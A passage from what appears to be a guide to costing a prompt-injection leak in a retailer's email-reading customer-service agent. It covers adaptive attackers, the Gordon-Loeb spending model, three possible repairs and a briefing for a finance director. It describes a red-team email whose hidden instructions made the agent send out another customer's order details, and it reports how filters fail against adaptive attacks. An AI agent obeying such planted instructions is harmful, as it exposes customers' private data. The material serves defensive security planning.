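The 14% applies to one email that the red team picked after trying 11 other wordings, not to a random hostile email. If 500 hostile emails arrive in a year but only 50 are as effective as the red team's, and the rest never work, the retailer should expect 7 leaks instead of 70. The "attempts" in the formula must therefore include only attacks about as effective as the one tested.

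Real attackers may also succeed more often than the red team's email did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which revise the hidden instructions based on how the defended system reacts. On one small open model, the highest success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

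Adaptive attackers also break the assumption that the number of attempts stays the same when the success rate changes. An attacker who wants 50 orders needs about 357 emails on average at a 14% success rate, and about 714 at 7%. Since email is almost free, the attacker may send twice as many, and a repair that halves the success rate would then save the retailer nothing.

Whether attackers persist depends partly on their costs, which an ordinary success rate doesn't measure. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how soon an attacker with a limited budget first succeeds, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successes that took more steps. The retailer's attacker needs about seven emails on average to get the first leak, so cost is unlikely to deter attackers.

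### How much protection is worth buying

A security budget can also be too large. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled the best amount to spend. Let $v$ be the probability that an attack succeeds without extra protection, and $L$ the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Spending $z$ lowers the success probability from $v$ to $S(z,v)$, so the net benefit is

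$$[v-S(z,v)]\,L-z$$

The company should keep spending until another pound spent on protection reduces the expected loss by only one pound. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function $S$, this level of spending never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$.

Diminishing returns limit how much is worth spending on protection. In an example from *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a company faces a 20% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million. The first $1 million spent on protection reduces the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million, and the fourth by $1 million, which only covers its cost. The company should therefore stop at $4 million, or 20% of the original expected loss.

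Gordon and Loeb assumed that the threat is fixed, that the company cares only about average losses, and that protection has no fixed costs. They left open whether the 37% limit applied to every function that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it does not, with a function for threats that enough money can remove completely:

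$$S(z,v)=v\left(1-\frac{z}{b}\right)^{k}\quad\text{for } z<b, \text{ and } 0 \text{ from there on}$$

Here $b$ is the price of complete protection, and $k$ controls how quickly returns diminish. The optimal spending can reach $\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{k-1}$ of the expected loss. This share approaches 50% as $k$ falls towards 2. Willemson showed how to adjust the function to meet all the original conditions. Without one of them, a smoothness condition, $k$ can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%.

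*SECAdvisor* (2023) cites a proof that the 37% limit does hold for log-convex functions. Roughly, a function is log-convex if each extra pound removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the pound before it. In Willemson's example, the last pounds remove a growing share.

Attackers who respond to defences can also change how much a defender should spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model and found that the original generally recommends too little spending. In some cases, it was rational for the defender to spend up to the full potential loss.

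The 37% limit is a poor rule for the retailer, because a partly built permission check protects nothing. Suppose the leak costs £10,000 a year, or £30,000 over three years. The rule would cap spending at about £11,000, but an £18,000 check that stopped the leak would leave the retailer £12,000 better off. When a repair can only be bought whole, the retailer should compare its cost with the loss it would prevent.

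The retailer's own loss also leaves out harm to customers whose details leak. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds the costs a breach imposes on other people. A company that counts only its own losses may spend less than would be best for everyone.

### False precision

Critics say such calculations make guesses look like measurements. Those quoted in Risk.net's *Modelling cyber risk* call FAIR's results guesswork, and some published figures support the complaint. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) starts from round inputs, such as a secondary loss of $4,000 to $14,000, and gives an annual loss of $55,884 for an attack that corrupts an AI system's data. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) ran 10,000 simulations of the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts and put the mean annual loss at $92.58 million. Running more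 simulations gives a more exact average for the chosen inputs, but it can't correct wrong inputs.

Defenders of money models can reply that somebody has to set a budget anyway. A director who refuses to pay £18,000 for a repair that would last three years has implicitly judged that the leak costs less than £6,000 a year, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Colour ratings also involve guesswork. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* reports that staff at the Swiss telecoms company asked what "red" or "high" meant. With a money estimate, the director can at least see that someone assumed 100 attacks a year and dispute the number.

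The objection is still right about how to present the results. The retailer should round its figures heavily and show the range. Someone outside the security team should estimate the loss per leak, because the team is asking for the money and could choose inputs that justify its request.

A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, writes that methods based on annual loss can show whether a measure is worth its cost but are little help in finding the best level of spending. The retailer only needs to know whether each of a handful of possible repairs is worth its cost.

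### Three possible repairs

The costs and effects in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost over three years | Assumed effect on this leak | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's access to other customers' orders | £18,000 (£15,000 at the start, then £1,000 a year) | Stops it | Requests for other customers' orders, sent directly to the order search, all fail |
| Have a person approve every email that contains order details | £60,000 (1,000 hours a year at £20) | Stops 90% of leaks | Reviewers catch leaks that testers have planted |
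| Filter incoming email for hidden instructions | £18,000 (£6,000 a year) | Halves the success rate | Testers who adapt to the filter still succeed much less often |

Removing access follows the advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely, so they should use safeguards that don't depend on the model to limit what a hijacked system can do. An agent that reads an outsider's email should have only that outsider's privileges. For the retailer, that means adding a permission check to the order search.

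The check must also verify who sent the email. If it trusts the address in the "From" line, an attacker can forge customer B's address and ask for the order directly. Testers should try forged addresses as well as every other route to the order data. These tests need far fewer runs than tests of the agent, because an ordinary permission check returns the same result each time for the same request.

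Human approval can also catch other kinds of bad email, but it slows replies, and the 90% figure is a guess. A reviewer who approves hundreds of correct emails may stop looking closely, especially if the screen doesn't show whose order each email contains. The retailer could test reviewers by planting 60 leaks among the normal emails over several weeks. If reviewers caught all 60, the upper limit on their miss rate would be about 5%.

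Filters have the weakest evidence of working against persistent attackers. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tested a common filter, PromptGuard, against a strong adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defence. The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 94%, and the agent completed slightly fewer of its normal tasks. The paper calls an attacker with this knowledge unrealistic but useful as a worst case. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

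*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations by hiding secrets in a model's instructions. An automated attacker sent ten prompts per round and improved them based on the replies. Of the defences that broke, the input filter failed first, in round 39. A fixed rule outside the model that blocked replies containing text from the instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

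That last result is weaker than it looks, because the test mostly detected leaks by searching the reply for the secrets or for runs of words from the instructions, which is nearly what the rule blocked. A reply with a secret spelled backwards could have passed both the rule and the test. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. Disguised secrets wouldn't get past the retailer's permission check, because customer B's details would never reach the model.

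A newer model might lower the leak rate too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it describes. But after an upgrade the agent would still have access to every order, and the team would have to measure the leak rate again.

In the middle case, the leak would cost £84,000 over three years. After subtracting the cost of each repair, the permission check would save £66,000, the filter £24,000 and human approval about £16,000. The estimate for the filter holds only if attackers don't send more emails to make up for it.

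The check and the filter cost the same, and the check stops more leaks, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the uncertain loss estimate. That estimate matters only for deciding whether to repair the agent at all. The check pays for itself if it prevents £6,000 of loss a year, or three leaks at £2,000 each. At a 14% success rate, about 21 attack emails a year would cause that many leaks. If each leak cost only £500, the check would pay for itself at about 86 attack emails a year.

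### The one-page briefing

This briefing is for the finance director, before any repair. The right-hand column explains each line and would not appear in the real document.

| Part | Text of the briefing | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | We sent our customer-service agent a test email with hidden instructions. In 7 of 50 tries, it sent back another customer's order details. | The count shows that the leak is real but does not happen every time. |
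| | The details went only to our testers. We are now searching past mail for real attacks. | The director will probably ask first whether criminals have already used this. |
| How sure we are | The leaked details match our order records. An engineer has confirmed that the order search gives any order to anyone who asks. | This rules out an invented order and identifies the fault that the money would repair. |
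| | This email probably works between 7% and 26% of the time. We do not know how many such emails criminals will send. | The second sentence gives the larger uncertainty, which more test runs would not reduce. |
| What it could cost | Our middle estimate is £28,000 a year. Our lowest is £700 and our highest is £1.3 million. | The range stops the director from treating £28,000 as a forecast. |
| | Option A pays for itself if it prevents three leaks a year at £2,000 each. | The director can judge this without trusting the middle estimate. |
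| The choices | A. Remove the agent's access to other customers' orders. £18,000 over three years. Stops this leak. | All the options use the same period, so the director can compare their costs. |
| | B. Have staff approve emails that contain order details. £60,000. Should stop most leaks. | "Should" signals that nobody has tested the reviewers yet. |
| | C. Filter incoming email. £18,000. A persistent attacker will probably get through. | The price matches option A's, so the director needs to see the difference in protection. |
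| | D. Do nothing. No cost now, but the leak stays open. | Leaving the leak open becomes a deliberate choice. |
| Decision requested | Please approve option A by 16 June: £15,000 now and £1,000 a year. The work will finish by 30 June. | The director can answer yes or no to a specific sum and date. |
| | Until then, staff will answer order queries. The £15,000 includes their time. | Customers stay protected during the work, and no extra bill follows. |
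| | Option A does not stop the agent from obeying hidden instructions in other ways, such as making refunds. We will test those next. | The director should not think that this payment makes the agent safe. |
| What would change our advice | If we expected fewer than about two such emails a month, option D would cost us less, though customers could still be harmed. | This is the assumption that the director is most likely to question. |
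| | If option A's price rose above £60,000, we would compare the options again. | Above that price, the filter would be better value in the middle case. |
| | If past mail shows a real leak, we will tell you and our lawyers the same day. | A real leak could create legal duties that do not depend on this calculation. |

The severity score, the framework labels and the transcripts belong in an attachment for the engineers. The finance director can choose an option without these details, but should know who can check them.
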